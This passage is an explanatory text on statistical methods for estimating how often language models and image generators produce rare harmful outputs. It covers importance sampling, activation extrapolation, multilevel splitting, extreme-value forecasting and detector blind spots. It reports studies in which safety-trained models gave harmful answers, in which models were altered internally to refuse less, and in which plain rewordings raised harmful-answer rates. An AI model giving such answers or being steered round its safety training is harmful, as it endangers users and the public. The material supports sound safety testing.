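The second form is an average over the altered model's outputs, in which each harmful output has the weight g(x)/a(x), the likelihood ratio. The tester can therefore draw N outputs from the altered model, add up the weights of the harmful ones and divide by N. This estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful output that the original can.

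For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful output once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives one half the time. In the ideal case, every harmful output has the same weight, 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 samples from the altered model are harmful, and the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 3% of that value. Ordinary sampling would take 10 million outputs to be as precise.

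Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to language models. They first showed that checking a single answer to a request can miss harmful ones. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no special wording to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they took one "greedy" answer, built by always choosing the most likely next piece of text, and 10,000 random answers. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

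| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model would show at least one "harmful" answer. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made fewer such errors. If its false-positive rate was the same for every model, that rate could not be much above 2 in 100,000, and false positives would account for at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

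To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers altered each model's internal processing so that it refused less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but moves the model further from the original, which makes the weights more uneven. They therefore used a small part of the requests to choose the version that should give the steadiest estimates. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

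This is a useful saving, though far below the 10,000-fold gain in the ideal example. The comparison also left out requests for which brute force had found nothing, so it gives little evidence about the rarest cases, where some estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion.

The estimate can also be too low, with no visible sign, if the altered model rarely gives the kinds of harmful answer that are most common in the original. Suppose 90% of the original's harmful answers are of a kind that the altered model gives only once in 100,000 attempts. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model would contain none of them 99% of the time, and the estimate would then be about a tenth of the true value. In the other 1% of samples, such an answer would get a very large weight, which keeps the method correct on average.

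Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to compare different wordings of the same request, having a language model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their most harmful rewordings. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability of a harmful answer to another wording of the same request.

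### Importance sampling with image generators

The method needs an altered model, the likelihood ratio for each output and access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on language models, which give a probability for each token they generate. Some image generators build a picture from visual tokens in the same way, so the calculation applies directly to them.

The probability of a finished image is harder to compute for diffusion models. But many of them draw a random image at each refinement step from a normal distribution whose mean the network predicts, so the probability of the whole series of steps is a product of known terms. The tester can use the ratio of two such products as the weight.

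Small differences between the models can make the estimate unreliable because they add up over many numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a compressed image of 16,384 numbers. If the two models' predictions differ by just 0.01 standard deviations for each number at each step, the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 50 × 16,384 × 0.01², or about 82, after 50 steps. Its standard deviation is then about 9, so weights whose logarithms are one standard deviation apart differ by a factor of roughly 8,500, and a few samples would dominate the estimate.

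Another option is to leave the generator unchanged and change the distribution of its random inputs. A GAN typically starts from a few hundred random numbers with a known normal distribution. Suppose it draws a harmful image whenever a certain combination of those numbers is more than 3.7 standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in 10,000 samples. Shifting the mean of that combination by 3.7 standard deviations makes the image appear half the time, and the weight is the ratio of the two normal densities. The tester must first find the right direction, and a harm with many separate causes would need many shifts. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial service can use neither approach and has to rely on ordinary sampling.

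### Estimating how many inputs lead to a rare output

Importance sampling for a fixed prompt doesn't measure how often high-risk prompts occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this by making the input random instead of the output. They estimated how often a random input would make a small language model produce a particular token. The models had one, two or four layers and always gave the most likely next token.

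The researchers compared two methods on tokens they chose, which came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They established the true rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each method only 65,536.

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and weights them by how likely they are to occur.
- Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs to estimate how often unusual activations would occur, without having to find an input that produces the token.

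The best version of the second approach splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. For example, suppose the token appears only if both parts are unusually large, and each part is that large once in 10,000 activations. The sample then contains about 6.6 large values of each part, which combine into about 43 artificial activations that produce the token. Dividing 43 by 4.3 billion gives an estimated probability of 1 in 100 million.

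The estimate is right if the parts are independent. The true rate is 1 in 10,000 if they always become large together, and zero if they never do. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, as the pixels of the parity texture do.

Importance sampling did best overall, followed by extrapolation. A simpler version of extrapolation that assumed a normal distribution barely beat a constant guess. Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation, because finding an input that produces an output can be impossible even when estimating the output's probability is easy. In their example, a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, so nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives an easy estimate of its probability.

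Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often fails to find any input that produces the rarest tokens, and so returns zero. Wu and Hilton's earlier study scored errors by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite scores by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

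They also adapted a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Start with a set of ordinary activations and score each by how close it comes to producing the token.
2. Keep those above a threshold and record what share they are.
3. Copy the survivors and vary the copies at random, while keeping them above the threshold and plausible as activations.
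4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the activations produce the token, then multiply the recorded shares.

If each round keeps a tenth of the activations, nine rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. The result depends on how well the researchers' model of plausible activations fits the real ones.

When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, this method did better than the earlier extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A cautious tester may prefer that bias, but the true probability can still exceed the estimate.

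All these experiments concern single tokens and artificial inputs, so they are far from estimating how often a generator will produce a harmful image. A tester could replace the token's score with a detector's score for an image. But a search for ever higher scores would also collect harmless images that the detector wrongly rates as harmful, so people would need to check the results.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

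*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the risk grows as a model receives more requests. It measures each test request's "elicitation probability", the chance that one randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and uses the highest values in a small test to predict the highest value among many more requests.

The prediction uses extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues convert p to the score ψ = −log(−log p) and assume that, among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score decreases linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The assumption implies that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p for the riskiest request by the same factor, which is 0.75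 in the following example.

| Number of requests | −log p of the riskiest request | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

A tester who had seen only the first two rows could predict the others. The probability of at least one harmful answer over all n requests is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), which can be high even when every p_i is low.

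The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

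Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a language model can compute that without generating any answers. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, where any answer containing a key term counted, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed one half.

Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to make such estimates more efficient. They split their rewordings at random and used 30% to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, since the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and both would have contained rewordings of the same requests.

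Extrapolation can fail completely when the worst requests differ in kind from the rest. For example, a test with 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing the odd wording in the first section's example, which occurs once in 100,000 requests. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores contain no information about it. Jones and colleagues also assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test, which may not hold if users adapt to the model. Their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests.

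For image generators, this approach needs only prompts, repeated sampling and a detector. But if the detector flags 1% of harmless images, every prompt appears to have a risk of at least 1%, which hides the differences among the safest prompts. The smallest nonzero risk a tester can record also depends on the number of images per prompt. With 16 images, as in the repeated test by Friedrich and colleagues, it is 1 in 16.

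### Harms the detector was not built to find

All these methods count only what the detector recognises. Zhang and colleagues tested how well image filters work outside their intended use by adding two of them to Stable Diffusion 1.4: a filter built for sexual images and Q16, the general classifier for inappropriate content that had flagged gas masks and guillotines in ImageNet. The table shows the share of risky prompts that still produced the intended content.

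| Content | No filter | Filter for sexual images | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 17.2% | 83.4% |
| Weapons and conflict | 84.6% | 81.6% | 36.5% |
| Blood | 67.6% | 67.0% | 18.0% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 91.2% | 75.7% |

The filter for sexual images stopped most of the pornography but fewer than 1 in 100 of the prompts that had produced blood. If a tester used this filter as the only detector, a generator that often drew bloody scenes could appear almost harmless. Neither a larger sample nor the correction for detector error would help, because t is close to zero for this kind of harm.

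Zhang and colleagues built a more accurate detector for their own evaluation, with an average accuracy of 91.8%. For each prompt, an image-interpreting model receives a description of the harmful element to look for, written by people who had already seen images containing it. This works well for known risks but gives no protection against a harm that nobody has described, or one that appears under a seemingly harmless prompt.

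A tester can look for such cases by asking people to review a random sample of the images that the detector passed and report anything harmful, not just items on a fixed list. If they find nothing in 3,000 images, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of the passed images contain harm that the reviewers would recognise. The tools described earlier that show where two image sets differ can suggest further groups of images to inspect. If reviewers discover a new kind of harm, the tester can build a detector for it and run it on the stored outputs.
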